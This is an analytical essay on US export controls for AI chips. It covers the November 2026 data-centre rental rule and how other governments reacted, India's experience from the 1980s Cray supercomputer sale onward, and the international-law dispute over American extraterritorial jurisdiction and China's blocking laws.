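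Thailand went further and endorsed the rule's purpose. Kirida Bhaopichitr, the vice minister for commerce, said in a television interview that Thailand did not want to be a hub for shipping American goods on to China and would examine data centres more closely. The interview also covered possible increases in US tariffs, which may help explain her tone.

Indonesia responded neutrally, saying it was reviewing the rule and asking industry about the likely effect on operations and investment. CNA's *US AI chip export curbs* (2026) also describes the government as still working out what the rule would do. Brazil said almost nothing. Gibson (2026), in *US chip crackdown drags Southeast Asia, Brazil into AI fight*, reports that it was "monitoring developments closely", but the article centres on a financial adviser's comments and is weak evidence of the government's views.

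In these reported statements, none of the five governments calls the rule discriminatory. That should count against the claim that they share China's view, but it doesn't show that they think the rule is fair. All five want American chips and investment, and Gibson's financial adviser expects the countries that settle with Washington fastest to attract most of the next round of projects, so they have good reason to keep any complaints private. Singapore has already begun talks about "trusted access" for its companies, which would improve its own treatment but not that of the other four.

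### Security and staying ahead

American officials say openly that they want the US to stay ahead. In September 2022, a month before the first controls on AI chips, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that in advanced chips "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible". The White House wanted the world's AI to run "on American rails" and spoke of "keeping frontier training at home". When the Trump administration dropped the Diffusion Rule, it promised to "maintain global AI dominance". In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, said the November 2026 rule would "help protect America's lead in the AI race".

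The same officials also give security reasons, often in the same documents. In its introduction to the Diffusion Rule, BIS warned that AI could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction, support powerful cyberattacks and assist mass surveillance. It also quoted the Export Control Reform Act, which says that national security "requires that the United States maintain its leadership" in science and technology. An official who cites "national security" may therefore mean preventing weapons development, staying ahead of competitors, or both.

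Under the Diffusion Rule, a company from a top-tier country that met every security standard could put no more than 7% of its AI computing power in any one middle-tier country, and no more than 25% in all of them together. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. Even if Microsoft had run a data centre in Switzerland to the highest standard BIS could devise, the rule would have barred it from raising its share there from 7% to 8%, though the increase would hardly have made smuggling more likely. Fear that spies might steal a trained model could explain part of this limit, but a wish to keep the industry in the United States better explains the rest.

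CSIS go further and read the rule as meant to keep middle-tier countries at least a generation behind the frontier, which they put at a training run of 10²⁶ operations. The cap alone would not have done that in 2025. A country that pooled 50,000 H100s in one place and ran them at 40% of peak speed could have carried out 10²⁶ operations in about two months, though few countries could have pooled all their chips. Such a country would have fallen behind later, as the largest training runs grew and its cap stayed fixed until the end of 2027. Still, CSIS argue that forbidding a country to compete is very different from telling it that it was never going to win.

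The United States probably aimed to make most countries other than China dependent rather than to keep them backward. It wanted them to use a great deal of American technology. In Brookings' account, the government would have created an artificial shortage in the middle tier and then picked a few American companies to distribute the chips. The November rule fits this pattern less closely. It sets no limit on how much computing power Malaysia may host, so it does little to keep the country short of computing, but it makes growth easier when the owner is American.

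China has a stronger case that Washington wants to keep it behind than that the rules discriminate against it. On 4 June 2026, after the Commerce Department moved to close what it saw as loopholes in the chip controls, China's Commerce Ministry urged the United States to "stop its discriminatory measures against China" (Global Times, *China urges US to correct erroneous practices*, 2026). Washington doesn't deny treating China differently, but says it does so because China is a military rival under an American arms embargo. The difference in treatment therefore proves little by itself.

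The terms on which BIS began to consider H200 sales in January 2026 are better evidence for the objection. According to the Federal Register, total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers receive, and American customers' orders must not suffer. A limit tied to American sales controls how many chips China gets relative to the United States, but does not affect whether a particular chip ends up with the Chinese army. However, BIS issued these terms so that it could consider sales it had previously presumed it would refuse, which would be odd if its aim were simply to deny China chips.

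### The complaint at the United Nations

China has also taken the complaint to the UN General Assembly, where it can state it in general terms and win support from countries with no particular dispute over chips. In December 2021 the Assembly adopted resolution 76/234, sponsored by China, on international cooperation in the peaceful uses of technology. In it, the Assembly expressed concern about undue restrictions on exports to developing countries and urged states not to keep restrictions that conflict with their treaty obligations. The resolution passed by 78 votes to 53, with 32 abstentions, which gave it a majority of the votes cast but the support of only about 40% of the UN's 193 members. The United States and many of its allies voted no, arguing that the text could undermine existing export controls. The Assembly adopted a follow-up in December 2022.

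The 2021 vote reflects an older dispute over nuclear, chemical and other technologies with military uses. Countries voted ten months before the first American controls on AI chips, so they can't have been judging those controls.

Resolution 78/311, on building AI capacity in developing countries, passed much more easily. China also sponsored this one, with more than 140 co-sponsors, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote in July 2024. It calls for a "non-discriminatory business environment" but leaves open whether an export licence is discrimination, which is presumably why the United States could accept it. In August 2025 the Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on governing it, but neither has any power over export controls. The two Chinese-sponsored texts suggest that nearly all states will endorse sharing technology, but that they disagree once a text asks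 them to loosen their controls.

Writers in Africa and Latin America have often worried more about American companies than about American licences. *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (2020), by the Ethiopian-born cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane, argued that countries in the Global South import Western technology "with little regulation or critical scrutiny", and called this a colonialism "driven by corporate agendas". Paola Ricaurte, who teaches in Mexico, wrote in 2019 that the systems that gather and use data "amplify historical forms of colonization". Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, told the UN General Assembly in September 2024 that AI was producing "a true oligopoly of knowledge", with control held by a few companies in even fewer countries.

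None of them was discussing chip controls, and Birhane's complaint is almost the opposite of one about being denied technology, since she sees too much foreign technology arriving on foreign terms. But all three could cite the November exemption, which makes chips for a data centre in São Paulo easier for an American company to get than for a Brazilian one. That will tend to increase the dependence they object to.

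### Risk, licences and where to draw the line

Defenders of the rules rightly reply that risk differs between countries. The Megaspeed and Speedmatrix cases give BIS reason to look harder at Southeast Asia than at Norway. But a list based on risk should also let a country earn removal. Malaysia already required permits for re-exports, and Indonesian officials raided Megaspeed's subsidiary in an inquiry the FBI had requested. Both countries ended up on the list anyway. BIS could answer much of the complaint by publishing its criteria for adding and removing countries, such as a number of confirmed diversions or a record of allowing end-use checks.

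Another reply is that a licence requirement is not a ban. Under the Diffusion Rule, BIS would have presumed approval for middle-tier buyers up to the cap, and foreign companies in the five countries can apply for licences now. This is a good answer for a university that can wait, but a weaker one for a Malaysian data-centre company whose customer wants 1,000 chips by March, because only its local American-owned competitor can promise a delivery date.

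Defenders also point out that any control list has to draw a line somewhere, and some country will always fall just on the wrong side of it. This answers much of the objection about Poland and Portugal, where a better-drawn line would have solved the problem. It doesn't answer the objection to the American exemption, because American companies would still have terms that no foreign company can get even if BIS took Thailand off the list and moved Vietnam to the top of it.

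### The same reports from data centres in America

One remedy would leave the controls in place and make data centres inside the United States report the same information that BIS asks of data centres abroad. No federal law in force appears to require an American data centre to tell the government how many AI chips it holds or who rents them. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI did require companies to report the location and power of computing clusters above 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s. That is about 130 times the size at which data centres abroad now need a licence to rent to Chinese companies. The duty ended when President Trump revoked the order, and the Commerce Department never finished the rule that would have required regular reports. California's law on frontier AI, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish safety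 plans and report serious incidents, but not to disclose chip inventories or customer lists.

The US currently demands more control over Chinese customers from Malaysian companies than from companies in Virginia. A Chinese company could apparently rent 1,000 H100s in Virginia without the licence that the same deal would need in Johor, Malaysia. Chips that Nvidia sells to a data centre in Virginia never leave the country, so export law doesn't apply to them, although other rules forbid Americans from knowingly helping China's military intelligence or weapons programmes. The Remote Access Security Act might close this gap.

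Requiring the same reports at home as abroad would be useful to the United States even if no foreign government cared about equal treatment. CSIS cites an estimate that more than half of the world's AI data-centre capacity is in the United States, so domestic reports could cover more computing power than all the foreign ones together. Domestic companies would complain about the cost and the risk to their trade secrets, as foreign companies do now. Congress would probably have to pass a new law, since the Export Control Reform Act deals with exports and President Biden's order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute about defence production.

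The remedy only partly answers the charge of discrimination. It would end the American exemption from reporting, but a Malaysian company would still be waiting for a licence while its American-owned neighbour installed its chips. Reporting would not be fully equal either, because American companies would report to their own government and Malaysian companies to a foreign one. Washington could narrow that difference by sharing some of what it learns, starting with the list of Nvidia importers that Johari has already asked for. BIS is taking comments on the November rule until 19 January 2027, and Malaysia could repeat that request in a comment without disputing the controls.

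## India's experience, from supercomputers to AI chips

India first bargained with the United States over a monitored computer in the 1980s, and the episode still influences Indian arguments about AI chips. Washington sold India a supercomputer on conditions that many Indians found humiliating, and the Indian machines that followed ran on imported processors. The usual account is instead that Washington refused the sale, Indian engineers built their own supercomputer, and the denial made the country self-reliant.

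### A weather computer under guard

Rajiv Gandhi, who became prime minister in 1984, wanted a supercomputer to forecast the monsoon. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*, such a machine could produce a 10-day forecast in five hours, while less powerful ones took more than 150. The same machine could also help design nuclear weapons and break codes. India had exploded a nuclear device in 1974 and bought most of its arms from the Soviet Union, so American officials worried about how India would use the computer and who else might learn from it.

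Washington already had a system for such sales. Johnston (1998), in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*, describes a safeguard plan from 1984 under which manufacturers negotiated exports with a group of government agencies. Japan, the only other country that made supercomputers, set up a similar system. The plan worked for a few years because the machines were large and scarce and needed constant help from the manufacturer, so a buyer could hardly get or use one in secret.

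American negotiators wanted Americans to operate India's computer and to be able to inspect it without warning. India refused both demands as infringements of its sovereignty. By December 1986 the Americans had reportedly dropped them, though the text of the deal stayed secret. In a March 1987 letter to Gandhi, President Reagan called the safeguards their officials had negotiated a "satisfactory base" for the export (National Security Archive, 1987).

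India had asked for a two-processor Cray XMP-24, but in October 1987 the United States agreed to sell it the single-processor XMP-14, for about $20 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*. Gandhi wrote to Reagan that month, in another letter in the National Security Archive (1987), that he hoped for a quick upgrade "to fully meet our requirements". A few weeks later his junior foreign minister, Natwar Singh, told parliament that the XMP-14 "meets India's needs", according to Rajya Sabha's *Purchase of Cray XMP-14 Super Computer from U.S.A* (1987). Gandhi's letter probably better reflects what the government thought.

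The computer went into service at a weather centre in Delhi in March 1989. ThePrint's *Indian-born scientist wrote to Obama on fossil fuel lobby* describes high fences, guards with rifles, and a rule that only Cray employees and American citizens could enter the computer room. Jagdish Shukla, a meteorologist who worked at NASA and set up the machine, was the only person of Indian origin allowed in. Martin and Raghuram wrote in *Fray over Cray* in the 1990s that the computer had been under "direct US security" until 1994. If these accounts are right, Washington regained through on-site security much of the control that India thought it had refused in the negotiations.

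The restrictions on use also had some effect. In May 1992 the Times of India reported that staff at the centre had turned away Indian engineers who wanted to run urgent calculations for a combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles. Indian newspapers called this American high-handedness, while Cray cited it as proof that the safeguards worked. Both had a point, because the engineers wanted to do what the conditions were meant to prevent, but on a computer their own government had paid for.

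Guards could police one computer in one room, but they would be much less useful at a modern data centre, where thousands of chips serve customers remotely.

Shukla later complained that the Americans had sold "a very ordinary computer" at full price. But Montek Singh Ahluwalia, a former senior economic official, said India could not have developed better forecasting models without a computer of that kind. India also seems to have eventually got the upgrade Gandhi wanted. According to Business Standard, by the late 1990s the centre was using an XMP-216, a larger model in the same series, which Cray still maintained under the original deal.

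Cray built a $10 million machine for a second sale, to the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, but American officials argued for two years over how to keep India from using it for nuclear weapons and missiles. India gave up on the purchase in December 1992. The following March, Stuart Auerbach of the Washington Post found the computer on Cray's factory floor in Wisconsin, where engineers were using it to test spare parts. In his report, reprinted in *Delayed delivery obsoleted a Cray XMP-EA SN1205 before delivery* (2021), he attributed the failed sale to both the delay and India's success in building its own computers.

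### What India built and what it imported

The Indian government set up the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC) to build those computers. C-DAC's *Supercomputing in India* says that the government did so in 1988 because the United States had denied India a supercomputer. "Denied" is too strong, since Washington had approved the XMP-14 the year before, and it was running in Delhi more than two years before C-DAC delivered its first computer. But Washington had refused to approve the stronger model, and the bargaining had taken two years, so Indian politicians had good reason to pay for an alternative.

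C-DAC delivered the PARAM 8000 in July 1991, after 300 person-years of work. Its engineers linked many cheap processors that worked on parts of a problem at the same time, instead of copying Cray's expensive custom ones. A PARAM cost about $350,000. By 1993, according to Auerbach, the latest model was 28 times as powerful as the Cray that India had given up waiting for, though far weaker than the best Crays.

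Such comparisons make a machine with many processors look faster than it is, because some steps in a calculation have to wait for others. If 5% of a forecasting program can't be divided up, 256 processors will finish it only about 19 times as fast as one. Lokesh Bhasin, who helped adapt the weather centre's program for the PARAM, said that the results were inexact and the performance unstable. By the time he said this, he worked for Cray's parent company. Vijay Bhatkar, the head of C-DAC, replied that the program had been written for a Cray and that the PARAM had still met its targets. India's main nuclear research centre, which had less reason to take sides, had built its own parallel computer but still wanted a Cray for its fastest work.

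C-DAC's PARAM supercomputers used foreign processors. According to C-DAC, the PARAM 8000 used chips from the British company INMOS, the 8600 from Intel and the 9000 from Sun. Goodman, Levin and colleagues (1994), in *High-Performance Computing*, explain that export controls did little to stop this because manufacturers made such chips in volumes of 100,000 or more, and tens or hundreds fitted in a suitcase. The harder part was writing software that made the processors work together efficiently, and C-DAC deserves more credit for this than for the hardware it assembled. Its engineers wrote an operating system for the PARAM and designed the network that connected the processors.

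India kept buying foreign supercomputers. In January 2018 its two fastest were both Crays, one of them at the same weather centre (Feldman, 2018, *India Installs Multi-Petaflop Supercomputers at Two Weather and Climate Centers*). In 2023 the government said it had given a French company's supercomputing business a contract of around $100 million for two more weather supercomputers.

In December 2025 the Ministry of Science and Technology told parliament that a national programme had installed 37 supercomputers (*Indigenous Initiatives for Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Specific Supercomputers*, 2025). Their combined speed was about 39 petaflops, or 39 million billion operations per second. El Capitan, the fastest American supercomputer a year earlier, was more than 40 times as fast as all 37 together. Indian companies make the servers for the newest PARAM machines to C-DAC's design, but the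 processors come from suppliers such as Intel, AMD and Nvidia. The ministry said it was still "contemplating" an Indian processor.

The claim that denial produced self-reliance is therefore about half right for computers. India learned to design, assemble and program them, and C-DAC had sold 30 by 1996, but India did not learn to make the processors, the most important component. Building computers around purchased processors would also be harder to repeat with AI chips, because several companies sold processors good enough for a PARAM and far fewer supply AI chips. Tata's planned chip factory in Gujarat would use manufacturing methods several generations older than those used for AI chips.

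### Rocket engines and the 1998 sanctions

The self-reliance argument is stronger for rockets. In 1991 the Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO) agreed to buy two cryogenic engines from the Russian agency Glavkosmos, along with the technology to make more. These engines burn extremely cold liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen, and can lift heavy satellites into high orbits. The US government said the deal broke the rules of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of countries that restrict missile exports, and in May 1992 it imposed two years of sanctions on both agencies. In 1993 Russia agreed to keep the technology and sell India more finished engines instead.

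Indians replied that such an engine makes a poor weapon, since crews have to load the super-cold fuel shortly before launch. This is a good technical argument about the engine, but American officials also worried, with some reason, that skills would pass from India's space programme to its missiles. The Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, an American group that campaigned for tighter export controls, later complained in *Made in America?* that the Commerce Department had approved a sale to the company that assembled India's Prithvi and Agni missiles.

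ISRO flew its new rocket with a Russian engine in 2001. Its own cryogenic engine failed on its first flight in 2010 and succeeded in January 2014, more than two decades after the original contract. India now builds these engines itself, which it might not have done as fully if Russia had supplied everything. But with the promised technology, it would probably have had a working engine years earlier. The episode supports the claim that denying a country technology can push it to develop its own, though with a long delay.

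In April 1998 an American computer company was seeking a licence to sell a supercomputer to India's Nuclear Power Corporation, according to The New York Times' *Should We Sell Supercomputers to Algeria?* (1998). India tested nuclear weapons the following month. American law required sanctions in response, and the Commerce Department put about 200 Indian organisations on the Entity List. The sanctions also interrupted American help with the flight controls of India's light combat aircraft, the project whose engineers the weather centre had turned away. Indian engineers finished the controls themselves, but the aircraft still uses an American engine. President Bush waived most of the sanctions in September 2001, so they did not last long enough to show whether India could have managed without foreign suppliers.

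### From target to member

Over the next two decades India joined most of the groups that had restricted it. It passed a law in 2005 against exports that could help others build weapons of mass destruction, and brought its own control list closer to international ones. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear exports, made an exception to let them trade with India for civilian purposes. India then joined three of the four main export-control regimes:

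- **June 2016:** the Missile Technology Control Regime, which Washington had cited against ISRO's purchase from Russia.
- **December 2017:** the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and civilian goods with military uses, including electronics.
- **January 2018:** the Australia Group, which covers materials for chemical and biological weapons.

China has blocked India's entry to the fourth, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, on the ground that India has not signed the NPT.

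Membership in three of the regimes requires India to license its own sensitive exports and gives it a say in what those regimes control. India can still object that a particular rule is unfair, but it can no longer easily argue that export controls are illegitimate in themselves. Membership did not give India a say over AI chips, because the United States imposed its chip controls under its own law instead of waiting for the Wassenaar countries, which include Russia, to agree.

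The US treated India better in other ways. In 2018 it put India in a group of close partners that could receive many sensitive goods without individual licences. In January 2025 it took India's main nuclear research centre, which had wanted a Cray supercomputer, off the Entity List. But that same week, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, which put India in the middle tier.

### Indian reactions to the Diffusion Rule

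Indian ministers said little in public, and the government's view reached the press mainly through an unnamed official, whom Outlook Business quoted in January 2025 in *Will American Curbs on AI Chip Exports Hurt India's AI Mission?*. The IT ministry had shared its concerns with the office of Ajit Doval, the national security adviser. The official said India would raise them through a technology partnership that Doval led with his American counterpart, and that the rule was "not an immediate crisis".

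Industry worried more about the longer term. Ashok Chandak, president of the India Electronics and Semiconductor Association, said that month that the immediate effect would be small but that the cap could delay very large data centres. Reliance Industries, for example, planned a 1-gigawatt data centre in Jamnagar with Nvidia. At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the site could power roughly 700,000 H100s, or 14 times India's standard cap for the three years to 2027. Reliance could have applied for the larger company allowance, but it would have had to accept American security reviews.

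The Takshashila Institution, a policy research centre in Bangalore, made the most careful Indian case against the rule. Pranay Kotasthane, one of its researchers, argued that the rule tried to do too much with one instrument: keep America ahead in AI, reduce security risks, help American companies sell abroad and serve foreign policy. Takshashila's *What the Repeal of the US AI Diffusion Framework Means for India*, published after BIS dropped the rule, conceded that the cap was far above current Indian demand and that India could have got all the chips it wanted for the next few years. Takshashila's main concern was strategic autonomy, India's term for making its own choices without depending on any one power. It feared that the uncertainty would send investment and skilled workers to top-tier countries.

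The concession may have been too generous. By February 2026 the government's AI programme alone offered researchers and companies about 38,000 GPUs. Many were less powerful than H100s, so each would have used up less of the cap than an H100, but private data centres were buying chips too. India might well have reached its standard cap before the end of 2027. It could have doubled the cap by agreeing to bring its controls into line with America's, so the terms of that agreement would have mattered more to India than the original cap.

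India's record on diversion also gave Washington some reason for caution. In October 2024 the US Treasury sanctioned Shreya Life Sciences, an Indian pharmaceutical company, over shipments of American technology to Russia. News reports had linked the company to exports of more than 1,100 Dell servers of a type built for AI chips. India's foreign ministry said that the sanctioned Indian companies had not broken Indian law. That may be true, but it would do little to assure American officials that chips sold to India would stay there.

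Indian commentators have written much less about the tracking of chips. Takshashila objected to the first version of the Chip Security Act, saying that it would make chips more expensive, raise fears of surveillance and reduce the autonomy even of countries on good terms with Washington. It preferred an international consensus built on open standards and voluntary disclosure. That approach would be much less intrusive for honest buyers, but smugglers would have no reason to disclose anything.

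*The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, published in the Indian trade magazine *Dataquest*, also criticizes the bill, but it is poor evidence of Indian opinion because its writer, Mike Flynn, works for an American industry association whose members sell the technology. He calls foreign worries about the security and privacy of American products "unfounded".

### India's position at the end of 2026

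India can now buy AI chips on better terms than Malaysia. It is not among the five high-risk countries in the November 2026 rule, or in the groups for which the rule restored older licence requirements, so an Indian-owned data centre can generally import Nvidia's chips without an individual licence. The rule's limit on renting to Chinese companies still applies, but it matters less in India than in Johor because India has restricted many Chinese technology companies since a deadly border clash in 2020.

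Trade talks brought India a political promise of more chips. In a joint statement in February 2026, the two governments said they would greatly increase trade in technology products, including GPUs. Later that month India joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure supplies of chips, minerals and other inputs for AI. India had not been among the founders in December 2025, which the opposition politician Jairam Ramesh blamed on Prime Minister Modi's worsening relations with President Trump.

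The joint statement set no quantity of chips and no terms for inspecting or tracking them. The Pax Silica declaration refers to protecting sensitive technology only in general terms. So India has not publicly accepted anything like the guards at the weather centre, or the security and reporting requirements that came with chip sales to the Gulf. But if Congress passes the Chip Security Act, its requirements would also cover chips sent to India. An on-site audit in Jamnagar would raise the same dispute over inspections that Indian negotiators had in 1986.

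India still depends on American chips despite official talk of AI sovereignty. IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw has spoken of developing Indian GPUs by 2029, but Takshashila considers rapid progress highly unlikely because India relies heavily on foreign software and machinery. For now, sovereignty mostly means having foreign chips in India, under Indian law, at prices local companies can afford. The opposition MP Raghav Chadha told parliament that a shortage of GPUs was holding back Indian AI, as reported in Lokmat Times' *GPU shortage, not lack of funds or talent, choking India's AI dreams* (2026). He blamed rising prices and disrupted supply chains, which better treatment from BIS would only partly fix.

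India and China both describe American controls as a way of keeping other countries behind, but China wants the United States to lift the restrictions, and it won't be offered a better rank under them while it remains the main target. India wants a higher rank and more chips, and has usually pursued both through private talks, trade deals and membership of the groups that write the rules. The United States could meet most of India's demands without selling China any more chips. India also objects to being excluded by China, which keeps it out of the Nuclear Suppliers Group while condemning American discrimination over chips.

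## The objection that US law reaches into other countries

In 1986 Indian negotiators objected to American inspectors entering an Indian weather centre. The owner of the Johor data centre objects instead to a US rule that determines whether it may rent its own chips to a Chinese customer, even though no American has to enter the building. International law bars one country's officials from acting on another's soil without permission, but it gives governments more freedom to make rules about what people do abroad, and the dispute is over how far that freedom extends.

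### Making a rule and enforcing it

The classic case on this distinction began in August 1926, when the French steamer Lotus hit a Turkish ship on the high seas and eight Turks died. Turkey prosecuted a French officer once the Lotus reached Istanbul, and France argued that Turkish law couldn't apply to him. The Permanent Court of International Justice ruled for Turkey in 1927, on its president's casting vote. The judges held that a state may not use its power inside another state without permission, but may apply its law within its own territory to many things that happened elsewhere.

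Most lawyers now think that a state also needs a genuine connection to whatever it regulates. Territory is the strongest connection, so Malaysia can regulate any data centre in Johor, whoever owns it. Nationality lets a government bind its own citizens and companies wherever they are, so Washington can restrict what Nvidia sells from Taiwan. A state may also regulate foreigners abroad who threaten its vital interests, such as spies or people who forge its currency. The most flexible ground is effects, meaning substantial harm at home from something done abroad. American courts have used it against foreign price-fixing cartels since 1945, and the European Union's highest court accepted a version of it in 2017.

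Even a valid rule is hard to enforce against a company with no assets or staff in the United States. The United States can fine a company that has money in America, arrest its managers when they visit, or ask another government to extradite them. In 2023 BIS obtained a $300 million penalty from Seagate for selling foreign-made hard drives to Huawei, the Chinese technology company, which it could do because Seagate has large operations in California. A Malaysian company with no American assets could ignore such a fine, but it would still need Nvidia's chips, and the United States could restrict its access to them.

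The US does not need jurisdiction over Malaysia to refuse to sell those chips. Governments may generally decline to trade, and trade treaties that limit this freedom have exceptions for security. So when BIS warns data centres that they may "face future export restrictions", it is mostly threatening something it may lawfully do. The legal objection is stronger against fining and prosecuting foreigners than against refusing to supply them.

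### One chip, four transactions

The American claim gets weaker as a chip gets further from its American seller:

| Transaction | How US law applies | Ground in international law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia ships a chip from Texas to Johor | Export from the United States | Territory; nobody seriously disputes it |
| Nvidia sells a chip that TSMC made, straight from Taiwan | Foreign direct product rule | Nationality of the seller; fairly secure |
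| The Johor company resells the chip to a company in Jakarta | Re-export | Origin of the chip's technology; disputed |
| The Johor company rents the chip to a Chinese firm | Change of use or user inside Malaysia | Origin, plus protection or effects; the weakest claim |

The foreign direct product rule dates from 1959. It covers some foreign goods that are the "direct product" of listed American technology or software. It also covers goods from a foreign factory if the factory, or a major piece of equipment in it, is such a product. Nearly all advanced chip factories use some American machines, so the rule can cover almost every advanced chip, including chips with no American parts.

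US legal authority over an Nvidia chip becomes disputed when a non-American owner resells it, while authority over a chip designed by a Chinese company is disputed from the time it is made. In 2020 the Commerce Department used the rule to stop TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, from making chips designed by its Chinese customer Huawei. The chips never entered the US, so their only connection to it was the American technology used to make them. TSMC stopped shipping to Huawei that September.

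A separate de minimis test normally exempts foreign products that contain little controlled American content. The limit is usually 25% of the product's value, or 10% for some destinations. Morrison Foerster explains that the November 2026 rule removes this exemption for its data-centre control. A supplier can't avoid the control by putting covered American chips into a foreign-made server, however small their share of the server's value.

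US control over chip rentals is the hardest to justify because both companies are foreign and the chips stay where they are. The rule applies to customers with Chinese parent companies, but the nationality ground lets a state regulate only its own nationals, and these customers are China's. The US therefore has to rely on the protection or effects ground. Use of the chips by the Chinese army would be a serious argument under either, but the rule also covers a Chinese company that trains a customer-service chatbot. To justify restricting that rental, the US has to argue that it will improve Chinese AI, that the army will benefit, and that Americans will be less safe as a result. Each step is possible, but the link between a rental contract in Johor and harm to Americans is indirect.

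The claim is weaker still when BIS applies it to past business. *China warns US of countermeasures over new AI chip remote access curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that until November Chinese firms could legally rent Nvidia's best chips in countries such as Thailand and Malaysia. In the new rule, BIS also made what Morrison Foerster call "significant but contestable" assertions about the legal status of data centres that had already served such customers. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS clearer authority under American law without strengthening its claim under international law.

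### The Siberian pipeline

US allies made the same objection in 1982. The Soviet Union was building a pipeline to carry Siberian gas to Western Europe, using European turbines and compressors that contained American parts or technology. After the Polish government imposed martial law in December 1981, President Reagan stopped American companies from exporting oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. In June 1982 he extended the ban to their foreign subsidiaries and to foreign companies making equipment under American licences. Some of these companies had already signed contracts to deliver the equipment.

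The European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, sent Washington a legal protest that August. It argued that goods and technology have no nationality, so a turbine in Scotland did not fall under American law just because its design came from General Electric. It also argued that a company in France did not become American just because Americans owned it. The Community rejected the argument that European companies had agreed in their contracts to follow American export rules. It said a government could not use private contracts to avoid the limits on its jurisdiction.

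European governments then told their companies to deliver. Britain used a 1980 law to forbid several companies to comply with the American ban. France ordered Dresser France, an American-owned company, to ship its compressors, and the United States cut the company off from American goods and technology. In September a Dutch court heard a similar case about Sensor Nederland, an American-owned company that had refused to deliver seismic equipment bound for the Soviet Union. The court found that none of the principles of nationality, protection or effects justified the ban, and ordered Sensor to deliver.

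Reagan lifted the sanctions on 13 November 1982, saying the allies had agreed on a common approach to trade with the Soviet Union. France promptly denied being party to any agreement. The Soviets finished the pipeline. Reagan never conceded the legal point, so the episode is better evidence of united allies' power over US policy than of what the law was.

The November 2026 rule, like the pipeline ban, reaches foreign companies and equipment they already hold. The main difference is that in 1982 France and Britain ordered their companies to disobey, while in 2026 Malaysia told its data centres to comply. These responses matter legally as well as politically, because customary international law develops from what states do and accept. If a government complies without protest, it is harder to argue later that the rule was unlawful. Malaysia could protect its position by stating in its comments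 to BIS that compliance does not mean it accepts American jurisdiction.

### China's protests and blocking laws

BIS has applied US export controls to Chinese chips as well as American ones. On 13 May 2025 it announced that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world violated those controls. It reasoned that Huawei had probably obtained the chips through a breach of the foreign direct product rule, so anyone who used them was dealing in illegal goods. BIS soon dropped the words "anywhere in the world" from the announcement but kept a warning about the legal risks. On 21 May China's Commerce Ministry replied that anyone who carried out or helped carry out the US measure might be breaking Chinese law. A company in Malaysia with Huawei chips could therefore be penalised by the US if it used them and by China if it refused to.

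China had been preparing such laws for several years. According to *China expands legal toolkit to counter foreign extraterritorial jurisdiction*, by the law firm Paul Hastings, the Commerce Ministry's rules of January 2021 address foreign laws that improperly stop Chinese parties from doing normal business with companies in third countries. The Johor rental fits that description well. A law against foreign sanctions followed in June 2021.

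In April 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, added a broader regulation, Decree 835. The law firm Reed Smith's *China issues regulations on countering foreign improper extraterritorial jurisdiction* explains how it works. Officials first decide whether a foreign measure is improper by considering whether it violates international law, whether the conduct has an "appropriate nexus" with the country claiming jurisdiction, and whether it harms Chinese interests. If they find it improper, nobody may carry it out or help to. Officials can put foreign companies that do so on a "Malicious Entity List", freeze their assets in China and stop them from trading there. Chinese companies that lose business can sue for compensation.

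The nexus test is close to Western lawyers' requirement of a genuine connection, and gives China a much better argument than a general complaint about suppression. But the officials can also consider any "other factors" they think relevant, which gives them wide discretion to reach the answer Beijing wants. CTILS's commentary *Legislative Restraint and Administrative Buffering* (2026) notes that the decree also expressly affirms China's own extraterritorial jurisdiction for the first time.

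Chinese officials used these powers quickly. On 2 May 2026, in its first order under the 2021 blocking rules, the Commerce Ministry told Chinese companies not to recognise or comply with American sanctions on five Chinese refiners accused of involvement in Iranian oil deals. Xinhua's *China to bolster opening up with better legal framework for foreign-related affairs* (2026) reports that officials also applied Decree 835 to two European Union investigations of Chinese companies, in May and August. The August case concerned the retailer JD.com. Global Times' *China counters EU extraterritorial overreach in JD.com probe* (2026) reports that the Justice Ministry complained that the EU had demanded "extensive and unnecessary information located in China". China therefore also objects to foreign demands for company records, even when no foreign official enters the country.

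On 17 November, China's Foreign Ministry called the new chip rule "long-arm jurisdiction" and accused Washington of interfering in trade between China and other countries, according to Xinhua. The Commerce Ministry made the same complaint that day and promised countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way", in the words of Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). In the reported statements, neither ministry said which rule of international law the United States had broken.

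The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting that left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved. Five days later, China made a concession by adding two months to its suspension of a ban on selling the United States gallium, germanium and antimony, metals used in chips and weapons (Global Times, *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals*, 2026).

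China appears not to have taken any countermeasure against the chip rule, or applied Decree 835 to it, by early December. It can act quickly. In August it answered American restrictions on Chinese telecoms, drones and other equipment by tightening controls on drone exports and banning six American entities from doing business with China, both with immediate effect, according to China Daily's *Measures unveiled to counter US curbs* (2026). Beijing probably held back in November to protect the trade truce, which runs until 10 January 2027. The threat of countermeasures may look more serious by 17 February, when the grace period ends for data centres that already serve Chinese customers.

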